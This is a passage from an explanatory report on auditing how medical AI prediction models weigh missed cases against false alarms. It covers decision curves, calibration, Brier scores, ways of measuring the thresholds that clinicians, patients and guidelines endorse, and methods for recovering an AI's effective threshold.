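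The proof takes a few lines. Let s be the share of patients whom the model flags, and let y be the share of those flagged patients who are ill. Then the true positives per person are sy and the false positives are s(1 − y), so:

net benefit = sy − s(1 − y) × t/(1 − t) = s(y − t)/(1 − t)

Since s and 1 − t are positive, the net benefit is above zero exactly when y is above t, which proves the first half of the rule.

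For the second half, treating everyone means treating the unflagged patients as well as the flagged ones. If z is the share of unflagged patients who are ill, then by the same formula, treating them adds (1 − s)(z − t)/(1 − t) to net benefit. This is negative when z is below t, so leaving them untreated is better in that case.

At a threshold of 10%, the AI in the example flags 250 people, of whom 86 (34.4%) are ill. Among the 750 it does not flag, 14 (1.9%) are ill. The AI is therefore better than both default strategies. The formula gives its net benefit as 0.25 × (0.344 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.0678, as before.

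The rule shows how miscalibration does harm. At a 10% threshold, the software fault from the start of this report, which halved every probability, would move the AI to the 20% row of the table and cut its net cases from 67.8 to 63.3. This loss is small, and the AI would still be far better than either default strategy.

Larger errors can make using a model worse than treating everyone or treating no one. If the fault divided every probability by ten, then at a 5% threshold the AI would flag only the 60 people who should have scored at least 50%. Among the other 940, 55 (5.9%) are ill, which is above the threshold, so the hospital would do better to treat everyone, even though the AI's AUC is still 0.90. If the AI instead overestimated risk so badly that everyone who should have scored at least 10% scored at least 50%, then at a 50% threshold it would flag at least those 250 people. Only 34.4%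 of them are ill, so using the AI would lose at least 78 net cases per 1,000 compared with treating no one.

Hoessly explains that underestimating risk leaves ill people untreated, which is most likely to make a model worse than treating everyone when the threshold is below the prevalence. Overestimating risk leads to treating well people, which is most likely to make a model worse than treating no one when the threshold is above the prevalence. Vickers and colleagues (2016) report that the Framingham model of cardiovascular risk, which overestimated risk in British patients, had a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used cutoff. By Hoessly's rule, the people it flagged at that cutoff had a risk of developing the disease no higher than the cutoff itself.

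A model doesn't have to be calibrated to be useful. In one of Hoessly's examples, 90% of the patients with a predicted probability of 80% are ill, and so are 10% of those with a predicted probability of 20%. The predictions are wrong in both groups, but the model does at least as well as either default strategy at every threshold. A model that is well calibrated on average may also be miscalibrated in opposite directions for men and women.

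### Cost curves and the Brier score

Computer scientists developed a similar tool, the cost curve, which plots the loss from errors instead of the benefit. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, show that a decision curve corresponds closely to one kind of cost curve, called a Brier curve. At a threshold t, the Brier curve charges 2(1 − t) for each missed case and 2t for each false alarm, and it uses t as the cutoff, just as a decision curve does. For the AI in the example at 10%, the loss per 1,000 patients is 14 × 1.8 + 164 × 0.2 = 58, or 0.058 per person. Millard and colleagues give the conversion:

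net benefit = prevalence − loss / (2(1 − t))

The net benefit here is 0.1 − 0.058/1.8 = 0.0678. At any given threshold, the model with the higher net benefit has the lower loss, so the better model is the same on both curves.

Net benefit and the Brier curve can disagree when comparing results across thresholds. Net benefit gives a missed case the same weight at every threshold and varies only the weight of a false alarm. The Brier curve varies both weights and keeps their sum at 2. Millard and colleagues argue that neither assumption holds in general. An older man may have a higher threshold for a prostate biopsy partly because complications are more likely and partly because he has fewer years of life to lose to a missed cancer, and net benefit doesn't account for the second reason. So although the AI in the example has a net benefit of 79.5 at a 5% threshold and 52.5 at 20%, we can't conclude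 that it does more good for people with the lower threshold.

Cost curves suggest a useful addition to decision curves. For each threshold, Millard and colleagues calculate the net benefit of every possible cutoff and plot the highest, which they call the upper envelope. In the table above, this is the largest AI entry in each column. The gap between the envelope and the model's own curve is the net benefit that better calibration alone could add. For the AI whose probabilities are ten times too low, the gap at a 5% threshold is 79.5 − 44.2, or about 35 net cases per 1,000. An auditor who sees such a gap knows that the AI needs recalibration, but not necessarily a better ability to tell ill people from well ones. The envelope is somewhat optimistic because it uses cutoffs chosen with hindsight.

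The Brier score, a common measure of how accurate probabilities are, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for ill and 0 for well. It is also the area under the Brier curve. For example, an ill patient with a predicted probability of 30% has a squared error of 0.7² = 0.49. On the Brier curve, the AI misses this patient at every threshold t above 30%, with a loss of 2(1 − t), and adding up those losses from 30% to 100% also gives 0.49. The Brier score is therefore the average harm from errors over every possible weighting, from counting only missed cases to counting only false alarms.

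Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected to this in 2017 because no clinician would consider most of these weightings. A model could get a good Brier score by doing well at thresholds of 60% or 80% that nobody uses for the decision at hand. Flores and colleagues reply that the average should cover a narrower range. Their bounded Brier score covers only thresholds between two limits and counts any prediction outside them as if it were at the nearest limit. With limits of 5% and 20%, the ill patient with a predicted probability of 30% adds nothing to the score, because the AI would flag this patient at every threshold in the range.

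Narrowing the range of thresholds can reverse how models rank. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer, for deciding who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Experts disagree about whether the threshold should be 1.66, 2 or 3%. A model trained with a focus on 2% had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others), but the best score for thresholds between 1.66 and 3% (0.000545 against 0.000662).

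The bounded score addresses the objection, and it is more convenient than a decision curve when a developer has to rank many models by one number. The curve shows more, because an average can hide that a model does well at one end of the threshold range and badly at the other. Both depend on someone choosing a sensible range.

Few machine-learning researchers use either approach. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 conference papers and found that fewer than 15% used the Brier score or a similar measure. In medicine, by contrast, nearly 2,000 abstracts a year mention decision curve analysis, according to Vickers and colleagues' 2023 count.

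### Overfitting and confidence intervals

If researchers calculate a decision curve from the same patients they used to build the model, the curve will be too high. The 2008 paper gives an extreme case in which a model is built from 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients, 10% of them ill. The model will typically have an AUC of about 0.70 on those patients, although it would do no better than chance on new ones. Researchers can correct for this by testing the model on other patients or by using cross-validation, which repeatedly builds the model on some of the patients and tests it on the rest.

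How to handle sampling error is more controversial. The 2008 paper gave a method for calculating confidence intervals for net benefit, but in 2023 Vickers and colleagues argued against using them to decide whether to adopt a model.

The argument is that a doctor with a patient in the room has to make a decision. Similarly, if one bus gets you to the station on time 70% of the time and another 67%, the first is the better choice, even if the difference is not statistically significant.

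They use a hypothetical model for prostate biopsy, tested on 600 men, to illustrate the harm of insisting on statistical significance. At a threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit is 0.1674, against 0.1574 for biopsying everyone, which amounts to nine fewer biopsies per 100 men without missing more cancers. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). A study with reasonable power to confirm it would need four or five times as many men. At a threshold of 7.5% it would need about 12,000, and at 5% even 250,000 would be too few. While waiting for such a study, doctors would go on doing biopsies that are unnecessary according to the best available evidence.

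Other statisticians want the intervals reported. In their 2023 paper, Vickers and colleagues cite an editorial in which Kerr and colleagues argue that policy makers need some measure of uncertainty, especially when current policy is to treat no one. Hoessly also recommends showing uncertainty. Vickers and colleagues accept that uncertainty matters for deciding whether to do more research, but they prefer methods that estimate the value of further data. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) offers one such method, which estimates the probability that each strategy is best and the net benefit we can expect to lose by choosing under the present uncertainty.

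The case against significance tests is convincing for a hospital that must choose today, but an auditor also makes claims about the AI. At a 5% threshold, the AI whose probabilities were ten times too low looked worse than treating everyone, because 5.9% of the people it did not flag were ill. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 4.4% to 7.4%, so the true value could well be below 5%. If the hospital can only use this AI or treat everyone, it should still treat everyone, but an auditor who reports that the AI does harm should also report the interval.

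### Choosing the threshold from the curve

The threshold expresses how people weigh the two errors, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to recommend the threshold where the curve peaks. Every decision curve is highest at its left edge, where false alarms carry no weight, the model flags everyone, and net benefit equals the prevalence. For a well-calibrated model, net benefit then falls or stays level as the threshold rises.

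Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT*, tested an AI that looks for bowel cancer that has spread to the liver. They report that net benefit was best at a threshold of about 50% and infer that the AI offers the "greatest clinical advantage" there. Using a 50% threshold means counting a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm, yet Mali and colleagues stress that missed cancers can delay treatment.

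Their figures suggest that miscalibration caused the peak. At thresholds below 30%, the AI's curve overlapped with the curve for treating everyone, which has a net benefit of about 0.20 at 30%. But with a cutoff of 44%, the AI found 338 of 410 patients with the cancer and wrongly flagged 91 of 520 others. Those decisions would have a net benefit of 0.32 at a 30% threshold. Recalibrating the AI could therefore make it much more useful to doctors with a 30% threshold than its curve suggests.

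Some authors may mean the threshold at which the model has its largest lead over the default strategies. For a well-calibrated model, this is always the prevalence, because that is where treating everyone and treating no one are equally good. In the example, the prevalence is 10%, and the AI's lead is 26.8 net cases at a threshold of 5%, 67.8 at 10% and 52.5 at 20%. The location of the peak therefore depends on the proportion of ill people in the sample, which researchers often set themselves.

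Agha, Yasin and AlShamsi (2025), in *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification*, compared 53 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with 104 outpatients who had no sign of infection. They report "maximum benefit at 25–30%". The prevalence in their sample was 34%, whereas they put it at 5 to 15% among emergency patients with a suspected infection. We can see how much this matters with a version of the formula from Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*:

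net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × t/(1 − t)

The test had a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 91.3%. At a threshold of 25%, its net benefit was 0.28 in the study's sample but would be only 0.06 at a prevalence of 10%. Agha and colleagues warn that their model was severely miscalibrated and that its thresholds should not be used in practice.

The sound procedure is to choose a range of thresholds before looking at the curve. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) sets a range of 5 to 30% in advance for a model that refers breast-cell samples for expert review or further tests. It states that a missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral at the 5% threshold and about 2.3 times as bad at 30%. The plot includes higher thresholds only for completeness.

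Vickers and colleagues (2016) show how a urologist might set such a range for prostate biopsy. About 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and a man's risk of high-grade cancer should be higher than that to justify a biopsy, so the range starts at 5%. It ends at 20% because few patients would refuse a biopsy if their risk were higher. Vickers and colleagues do not think patients need to help set the range for a study, as long as the investigator allows for differences in what patients want. A rough range may be enough for choosing between two models, but an auditor who wants to show that an AI weighs errors differently from the people it serves needs better evidence of what those people accept.

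## Measuring the weighting that clinicians, patients and institutions endorse

An auditor needs an endorsed threshold to say that an AI weighs errors wrongly. This is the threshold, or range of thresholds, that an institution or a named group of clinicians or patients accepts as right for a decision. Researchers have six main ways to find one.

| Method | What researchers ask or observe | Threshold |
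|---|---|---|
| Direct question | At what probability of illness would you act? | The answer itself |
| Number to treat | How many people would you treat to help one? | 1/N, for an answer of N |
| Discrete choice experiment | Which of two tests would you rather have? | 1/(1 + W), where W is the number of extra false positives people accept per extra true positive |
| Decision analysis | How good and how likely is each outcome? | H/(H + B) |
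| Observed practice | Whom do clinicians treat, and how high is the risk? | The risk at which they treat half of patients |
| Guideline | Whom does an institution tell clinicians to treat? | The stated risk, or the risk of patients who only just qualify |

The methods should give the same threshold. The urologist with a threshold of 10% would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer. In a choice experiment, that urologist should accept nine extra false positives per extra cancer, which also gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. But the methods' results can differ more than tenfold, even for one decision in one group of hospitals.

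### One decision, five methods

Hospital patients sometimes develop blood clots in their veins. Heparin makes clots less likely but can cause bleeding, so guidelines recommend preventive treatment only for patients at high risk. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?*, point out that none of these guidelines gives the probability that counts as high. They tried five ways of finding this threshold at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, using the records of 41,036 patients and a survey of 214 physicians. They estimated each patient's risk of a clot with the clinic's own prediction model.

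| Method | Threshold | Patients above it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision analysis, ignoring cost | 0.3% | 75.4% |
| Highest sum of sensitivity and specificity | 0.52% | 30.6% |
| Median risk at the guideline cutoff of a points score | 0.52% | 30.6% |
| Physicians' behaviour | 0.55% | 29.2% |
| Decision analysis, at $100,000 per quality-adjusted life year | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| Survey: what probability is high-risk? | 5% | under 0.5% |
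| Survey: how many would you treat to prevent one clot? | 5.4% | under 0.5% |

The decision analysis compares expected health with and without heparin, measured in quality-adjusted life years (a year in full health counts as one). At a risk of 0.3%, the benefit equals the harm. Including cost raises the threshold to 1.0%, the risk at which heparin costs $100,000 for each quality-adjusted life year gained. Three-quarters of patients qualify for treatment if cost is ignored, and 7% if it is included.

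In the survey, the median physician considered a 5% probability of a clot to be high-risk, and would treat at most 50 patients to prevent one clot. Heparin prevents about 37% of clots, so treating 50 patients prevents one if each has a risk of 1/(50 × 0.37), or 5.4%. The two medians therefore roughly agree, but physicians who named a low probability were no more willing than others to treat many patients for each clot prevented. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

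The wording may be part of the reason. The question about high risk did not mention treatment, and a physician can reasonably treat people whose risk they would not call high. Physicians answered that question on a slider from 0 to 10%, and the median answer was the slider's midpoint. Answers to the other question ranged from 1 to 1,000, even after Mittman and colleagues removed answers of 2,000 and 1,000,000.

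The physicians' behaviour implied a much lower threshold. To find it, Mittman and colleagues used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the share of patients treated, s, at each level of risk, x:

ln[s/(1 − s)] = a + bx

The left side is zero when physicians treat half of the patients, so the threshold is −a/b, which here was 0.55%. At that risk, physicians have to treat about 490 patients to prevent one clot, roughly ten times the limit that the median physician gave in the survey.

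Physicians' behaviour is an imperfect measure of what they want. The hospitals required physicians to use a calculator, based on the prediction model, that flagged patients as high-risk above 0.75%. Treatment became more common as risk rose, then levelled off above 0.75%. Physicians who used the calculator treated 48% of their patients, while those who bypassed it treated 76%. An auditor who took 0.55% as the clinicians' own standard would therefore partly be measuring the software's influence on them.

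Mittman and colleagues favour a threshold of about 0.5%, because three methods gave values between 0.52% and 0.55%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because choosing the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity is the same as maximising net benefit at a threshold equal to the prevalence. For a well-calibrated model, that cutoff is the prevalence, however bad anyone thinks clots and bleeding are.

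Guidelines treat a Padua score of 4 points or more as high-risk. That cutoff reflects a judgment, but a vague one, because patients with exactly 4 points had predicted risks from 0.35% to 6.3%, with a median of 0.52% and a mean of 0.76%. If Mittman and colleagues had used the mean as their threshold, 13% of patients would have been above it instead of 31%.

### How many false alarms is one cancer worth?

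In a discrete choice experiment, participants choose between options, and researchers infer how much of one feature they will give up for another. Nobody has to state a probability. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) used this method for CT colonography, a bowel scan that can find cancers and polyps (growths that may become cancerous). A false positive leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Participants learned that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel.

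The standard scan in the experiment found 85% of cancers and had a specificity of 95%. An "enhanced" scan found 95% of cancers, or one more cancer for every 5,000 people screened. Its specificity fell in steps from 95% to 10%, and participants said at each step which scan they preferred. Similar questions covered polyps. The analysis included 72 patients and 50 professionals, such as radiologists, surgeons and nurses. The next table gives the median number of extra false positives they accepted for each extra case found, and converts it to a threshold for colonoscopy.

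| | Extra false positives per extra case | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, patients | 4,250 | 0.024% |
| Cancer, professionals | 1,250 | 0.08% |
| Polyps, patients | 22 | 4.3% |
| Polyps, professionals | 6 | 14% |

The patients' median of 4,250 was the highest number offered, so their true median could be higher and their threshold lower. Even at 4,250, about eight or nine people would have a perforated bowel for each extra cancer found.

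The patients probably did not mean literally that they would accept 4,250 extra false alarms per extra cancer found. Of 5,000 people screened, 10 have cancer. The standard scan finds an average of 8.5 of them and causes about 250 false alarms. Giving everyone a colonoscopy instead would find all 10, assuming it misses none, but would also examine 4,990 healthy people. If each of those examinations counts as a false alarm, that is about 3,160 extra false alarms per extra cancer found. Anyone who really accepts 4,250 should therefore prefer to go straight to colonoscopy, while a professional who accepts 1,250 should prefer the scan. Boone and colleagues did not offer this option, but it would have been a good check on the answers.

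The ratios also depend on the conversion from specificity to false positives. Professionals accepted a fall in specificity of 25 percentage points for cancer and 15 for polyps, and patients accepted 85 and 55. These answers are fairly similar for the two conditions, but the resulting ratios are about 200 times higher for cancer, mostly because polyps were 125 times as common as cancer in the experiment. Participants saw the numbers of people as well as the percentages, but if they mainly responded to the percentages, the ratios are a poor measure of how they weigh the errors.

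There is some evidence that the patients did care more about finding cancer. Boone and colleagues also asked what people would pay for a scan that found 10 percentage points more cancers with no loss of specificity. The median patient named £201 to £500 and the median professional £101 to £200, even though the patients' household income was about half that of the professionals. The question involved no false positives, so misunderstanding false positives cannot explain the answers. About a quarter of participants declined to name a price.

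### When people refuse to trade

In the cancer questions, 27 of the 72 patients (38%) and 3 of the 50 professionals (6%) preferred the enhanced scan however many false positives it produced. Taken literally, this answer implies a threshold of zero, and an AI that followed it would send everyone for a colonoscopy. People might give this answer for several reasons, and an auditor should treat those reasons differently.

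Some participants may have a limit above 4,250, which a wider range of options would reveal. Others may not have thought about the harm from false alarms. When participants accepted even the lowest specificity, Boone and colleagues showed them extra slides about the possible harms, and 16 of the 47 who saw these slides for the cancer questions then agreed to trade. The patients who still refused were older and poorer and had left school earlier than those who traded. This may mean they found the task difficult, but it could also reflect different values. Boone and colleagues kept them in the medians so as not to ignore strongly held beliefs.

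A third possibility is that people want the test for its own sake. In the Australian interview study *Factors affecting patient decisions to undergo testing for cancer symptoms*, a 64-year-old woman said she would want a test whether her risk was 1% or 5%, because "my fear of getting cancer outweighs the percentage". If a negative result brings a well person relief, testing well people does less net harm than the formula assumes. H could even be negative, which would make a threshold of zero reasonable. But this reasoning doesn't extend to everything that follows from the test, since an unnecessary operation brings little relief.

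False alarms can also do lasting harm. Mathioudakis, Salakari and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening*, describe European studies in which women with false-positive mammograms were still worse off psychologically three years later than women with negative results, but an American study found that the anxiety had passed within a year. Women in the 22 studies reviewed were generally willing to accept false positives in return for earlier diagnosis. Mathioudakis and colleagues have only moderate confidence in this finding, largely because many participants seemed to understand the harms poorly. In one survey, more than a tenth of women said they would accept overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble) in the entire population, which suggests they had not understood the question.

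In *Preferences for cancer investigation*, Banks, Hollinghurst and colleagues described symptoms to people at British general practices and asked whether they would want an investigation for cancer. According to the University of Exeter's *Most patients want cancer testing, even if symptoms are low risk*, 88% of the 3,649 participants chose investigation even when the risk was low, and the share rose only slightly when the risk was above 1%. Most of these people apparently have a threshold below 1%, which means they consider a missed cancer more than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation.

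In *Patient preferences for investigating cancer-related symptoms in Australian general practice*, 3,013 people chose between testing strategies that differed in cost, waiting time and other practical details. Waiting time and cost mattered most, and people were more inclined to go without a test if their symptoms carried a cancer risk of 1% or less, even though the researchers did not tell them the risk. A threshold from a survey in which testing is free and immediate may therefore be too low for a real clinic.

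### Do clinicians have a threshold?

All these methods assume there is a threshold to find. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested this assumption on 41 people, nearly all practising physicians. Each read three vignettes (short descriptions of invented patients) about pulmonary embolism and three about acute leukaemia. The probability of an embolism was always 50%, but the benefit of treatment relative to its harm varied.

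| Benefit relative to harm | Would treat for embolism | Would treat for leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | 88% |
| Medium | 98% | 66% |
| Low | 39% | 20% |

As the threshold model predicts, fewer physicians treated when the benefit was smaller relative to the harm. But they did not follow the 1975 formula closely. Even in the embolism vignette with the lowest benefit, the formula recommended treatment, but 61% of the physicians withheld it. They had been told how the formula worked before the first vignette, so difficulty with the arithmetic is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

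Djulbegovic and colleagues found that their dual-process model, which adds intuition and regret, matched the decisions best overall. But the comparison favours their model, because the model used each physician's own regret ratings while the formula gave everyone the same threshold. In the embolism vignette with the highest benefit, the model matched 73% of decisions and the formula matched all of them. The experiment is good evidence that physicians respond to benefit and harm, but weaker evidence about how they combine them.

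Other researchers vary the probability of illness and keep the rest of the case fixed. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, showed 200 American and Swiss clinicians vignettes with randomly chosen probabilities and asked whether they would rule the illness out, order tests or treat. For influenza, the Americans began testing at a 4.5% probability and the Swiss at 32%. For acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart), the Americans began treatment without further tests at 76% and the Swiss at 58%. Neither group was consistently more cautious. The vignettes about two other conditions gave no clear results, perhaps because they were poorly worded.

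*Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* (De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues, 2020) compared general practitioners in the same two countries. For a sore throat that might be a streptococcal infection, American doctors treated without a test once the probability reached 61%, while the Swiss threshold was 100%. A rapid test is available, and Swiss doctors learn to use it even when an infection is likely, so their threshold doesn't imply that they think needless antibiotics are infinitely worse than an untreated infection. The threshold depends on the alternative to treatment as well as on the weighting of errors, as do the two thresholds in Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 model.

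This study also shows how doctors' misjudgments of probability can distort a measured threshold. De Alencastro and colleagues built each vignette from symptoms with a known probability of disease and asked the doctors to estimate that probability. For appendicitis, only 29% of the estimates were in the right range, and 61% were too low. Measured against the known probabilities, the doctors started testing for appendicitis at 52%. They may have believed the risk at that point was much lower, in which case 52% overstates the risk they would knowingly leave uninvestigated. The known probabilities were also probably too high for general practice, because they came from hospital studies. So the high threshold of 52% does not show that these doctors care little about missed appendicitis.

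### When intuition and calculation disagree

Tuberculosis gives the clearest example of a gap between what physicians say and what their own estimates imply. *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 242 physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh about patients who might have tuberculosis despite a negative sputum test. On a ten-point scale of harm, the median rating was 9 for leaving a patient with tuberculosis untreated and 3 for treating someone without it. This 3-to-1 weighting implies treating patients whose probability of tuberculosis is above 25%.

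Sreeramareddy and colleagues then calculated the weighting from the consequences of each error. In published studies, untreated tuberculosis kills about 55% of patients and leaves another 19% with lasting illness, which the physicians considered a quarter as bad as death. Treatment kills 0.09% and causes serious illness in 5.8%, which they considered 60% as bad as death. This gives:

- harm of a missed case: 55 + 19 × 0.25 ≈ 60
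- harm of needless treatment: 0.09 + 5.8 × 0.6 ≈ 3.6

The ratio is about 17 to 1, which gives a threshold close to 6%. When the physicians' own estimates of death and illness replaced the published ones, the median threshold was even lower, at 2.9%. The physicians overestimated deaths from treatment about eightfold, but this can't explain the gap, because the 2.9% already includes that error.

The scale can explain some of it. If physicians answer in whole numbers and score needless treatment above zero, the most lopsided ratio they can give is 10 to 1, which means a threshold of 9%. They could not have expressed a threshold of 3% this way. But the scale is unlikely to be the only reason, since most physicians gave ratios well below 10 to 1. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* reports an intuitive threshold of 52.5% among clinicians in Rwanda, against calculated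 thresholds of 2.7 to 11.9%.

That review suggests the calculations may leave out real harms. Treating everyone with a 3% risk could overwhelm clinics in poor countries, and a patient who receives tuberculosis drugs may go without treatment for the illness they actually have. For the South Asian physicians, however, these harms would turn a ratio of 33 to 1 into 3 to 1 only if they made needless treatment about eleven times as bad as the calculation assumes.

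The review describes a vignette experiment by Boyles and colleagues in which clinicians decided whether to treat HIV patients for possible tuberculosis. Their treatment threshold was about 80% for stable hospital patients and 3.4% for unstable ones. A lower threshold for unstable patients makes sense because delay is more dangerous for them. An auditor who asked for a single "tuberculosis threshold" would miss this difference.

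If intuition and calculation disagree, neither automatically counts as the endorsed threshold, because physicians may have made a mistake or the formula may have omitted something they care about. One way to find out is to show people what their answer implies and let them revise it, as Boone and colleagues did with their extra slides. The tuberculosis review recommends formal consensus methods, such as the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's opinions between rounds. It found no study that had used these methods to set a tuberculosis threshold.

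### Thresholds in guidelines

Institutions sometimes publish a threshold, so an auditor doesn't have to infer one. *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated in April 2026), a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), sets out which patients general practitioners in England should refer urgently. NICE based most of these recommendations on a 3% risk that the patient's symptoms are due to cancer. A 3% threshold implies that failing to refer a patient with cancer is about 32 times as bad as referring one without it.

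NICE chose this weighting by committee consensus rather than deriving it from measured benefits and harms. Few recommendations in its previous guideline had applied to risks below 5%. The committee wanted a lower figure to improve diagnosis, and agreed on 3% after considering the financial costs and clinical downsides. NICE's *Appendix B stakeholder consultation comments table* describes the approach as consensus-based and pragmatic, and reports that stakeholders found it broadly reasonable. The 3% figure is therefore a good record of what an institution accepts, but not proof that it is the best threshold.

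NICE makes exceptions to the 3% threshold. It recommends referring children and young people at lower risks, but doesn't specify a number. It also does not apply the threshold to tests that general practitioners can routinely order themselves, such as blood tests and chest X-rays. An AI that orders a chest X-ray for a patient with a 1% risk of lung cancer therefore does not depart from the 3% standard.

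A public health service also has to consider how many people it can investigate. In *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people*, Moore, Price and colleagues (2021) used the records of 150,921 English adults aged 40 or over to estimate the effect of lowering the threshold. They found that lowering it to 2% would make 8% more patient records eligible for urgent investigation, which they consider manageable, while lowering it to 1% would make 136% more eligible. Many of the patients in the British vignette study would want investigation at a 1% risk, but they did not have to consider how their choice would lengthen the queue for everyone else.

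Some guidelines set a cutoff on a test result without stating the risk it corresponds to. NICE's *Rationale and impact* explains why the committee chose age-specific PSA cutoffs for prostate cancer referrals. The evidence did not clearly favour them over a single cutoff, but they were already established in practice, and a single low cutoff would have led to unnecessary biopsies and a large increase in referrals. The committee plainly weighed missed cancers against false alarms, but an auditor would need data on the risk at each PSA level to convert its decision into a threshold probability.

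Even a guideline that states a percentage can mislead, because the percentage may be a group's average risk. NICE's 3% is a positive predictive value for everyone with certain symptoms. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, point out that such a group includes people with much lower and much higher risks. Their example is CA125, a blood protein that can indicate ovarian cancer. Among women at or above the usual cutoff of 35 units per millilitre, 9% have ovarian cancer, but a woman exactly at the cutoff has only a 1% risk.

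The threshold is the risk at the cutoff, which is 1%, so acting on every result of 35 or more implies a weighting of 99 to 1. An auditor who used the 9% average risk would get a weighting of 10 to 1, and might fault an AI for investigating women with a 1% risk, even though the usual cutoff also leads to their investigation.

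## Recovering the weighting an AI system acts on

After finding the endorsed threshold, an auditor needs to find the AI's own threshold, which can be defined in two ways. The implied threshold is the one that best explains the AI's decisions, given the probabilities it reports. The effective threshold is how often patients at the margin of those decisions are actually ill, regardless of the probabilities the AI reports for them. The two are equal if the AI is well calibrated. The auditor's method depends on what information is available from the AI.

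| What the auditor can see | How to find the threshold | Kind of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's cutoff | Read it off | Implied |
| The AI's scores and cutoff, and patients' outcomes | Count how many patients near the cutoff are ill | Effective |
| The ROC curve, the operating point and the prevalence | Measure the slope of the curve | Effective |
| Only text answers | Ask for probabilities and decisions separately, and fit a curve | Implied |

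### When the cutoff is visible

Some AI systems report a probability for each patient and act when it reaches a fixed cutoff. That cutoff is the implied threshold, but it can be a poor guide to what happens to patients because the probabilities may be wrong.

Suppose a developer trains an AI on a sample in which half the people are ill, and a hospital then uses it on the 1,000 patients of the running example, 10% of whom are ill. The odds of illness (the number of ill people for each well person) were 1 to 1 in the training sample but are 1 to 9 in the hospital. If nobody corrects for this, the AI will overstate every patient's odds ninefold. A patient whose probability of illness is really 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, will get odds of 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50%. The ranking of the patients stays the same:

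| Probability the AI reports | People | Ill | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 69 to 90% | 90 | 27 | 30% |
| 50 to 69% | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| 32 to 50% | 100 | 7 | 7% |
| under 32% | 650 | 7 | 1% |

The AI's effective threshold is about 10%, because 14% of the patients just above its cutoff are ill, compared with 7% of those just below it. At that threshold, missing an ill patient counts nine times as much as flagging a healthy one, although the cutoff of 50% makes the two errors seem to count equally. This AI flags the same 250 people as the original AI did with a cutoff of 10%, so doctors with a 10% threshold should be happy with its decisions. If an engineer corrected the probabilities but left the cutoff at 50%, the AI would flag only 60 people and miss 55 of the 100 who are ill.

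To estimate the effective threshold, auditors need outcomes for patients close to the cutoff, who may be few. With 100 patients in each row, the 95% confidence interval is about 9 to 22% for the row above the cutoff and 3 to 14% for the row below. Adding patients further from the cutoff would narrow the intervals but bring back the problem with the CA125 test, where the average risk of everyone flagged was much higher than the risk at the cutoff.

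In their emergency triage study, Yamin and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities. To work around this, they suggest that a hospital's clinicians choose a weighting, such as 5 to 1, and review a sample of local cases. The hospital then uses the cutoff that gives the lowest total harm on those cases at that weighting. For the AI in the table and a weighting of 9 to 1, the cutoff would be 50%. This method doesn't correct the probabilities, and it works only as long as the relationship between reported and actual risk stays the same.

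### Reading the weighting off an ROC curve

A published evaluation may give an AI's ROC curve and operating point but not its scores. An auditor can still recover a threshold by assuming that the operating point is the best one on the curve. Write π for the prevalence, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. The net benefit is then:

net benefit = π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR × t/(1 − t)

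Lowering the cutoff slightly raises both rates. The extra true positives add π × (rise in TPR) to the net benefit, and the extra false positives subtract (1 − π) × (rise in FPR) × t/(1 − t). At the best operating point on a smooth curve these two amounts are equal, because otherwise a small move in one direction would increase the net benefit. Setting them equal gives the slope of the curve at that point:

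slope = (rise in TPR) / (rise in FPR) = ((1 − π)/π) × t/(1 − t)

An auditor who has measured the slope can rearrange this to find the threshold:

t/(1 − t) = slope × π/(1 − π)

The right-hand side is also the odds of illness among the patients the lower cutoff adds. The slope therefore gives the effective threshold, even for a badly calibrated AI, because the ROC curve depends only on how the AI ranks patients.

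In the running example, lowering the cutoff from 20% to 10% raises the true-positive rate by 14 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 9.6, a slope of 1.46. At a prevalence of 10%, this corresponds to a threshold of 14%. Lowering the cutoff from 10% to 5% gives a slope of 0.68 and a threshold of 7%. The curve bends at the 10% cutoff, so anyone with a threshold between 7% and 14% would choose that cutoff.

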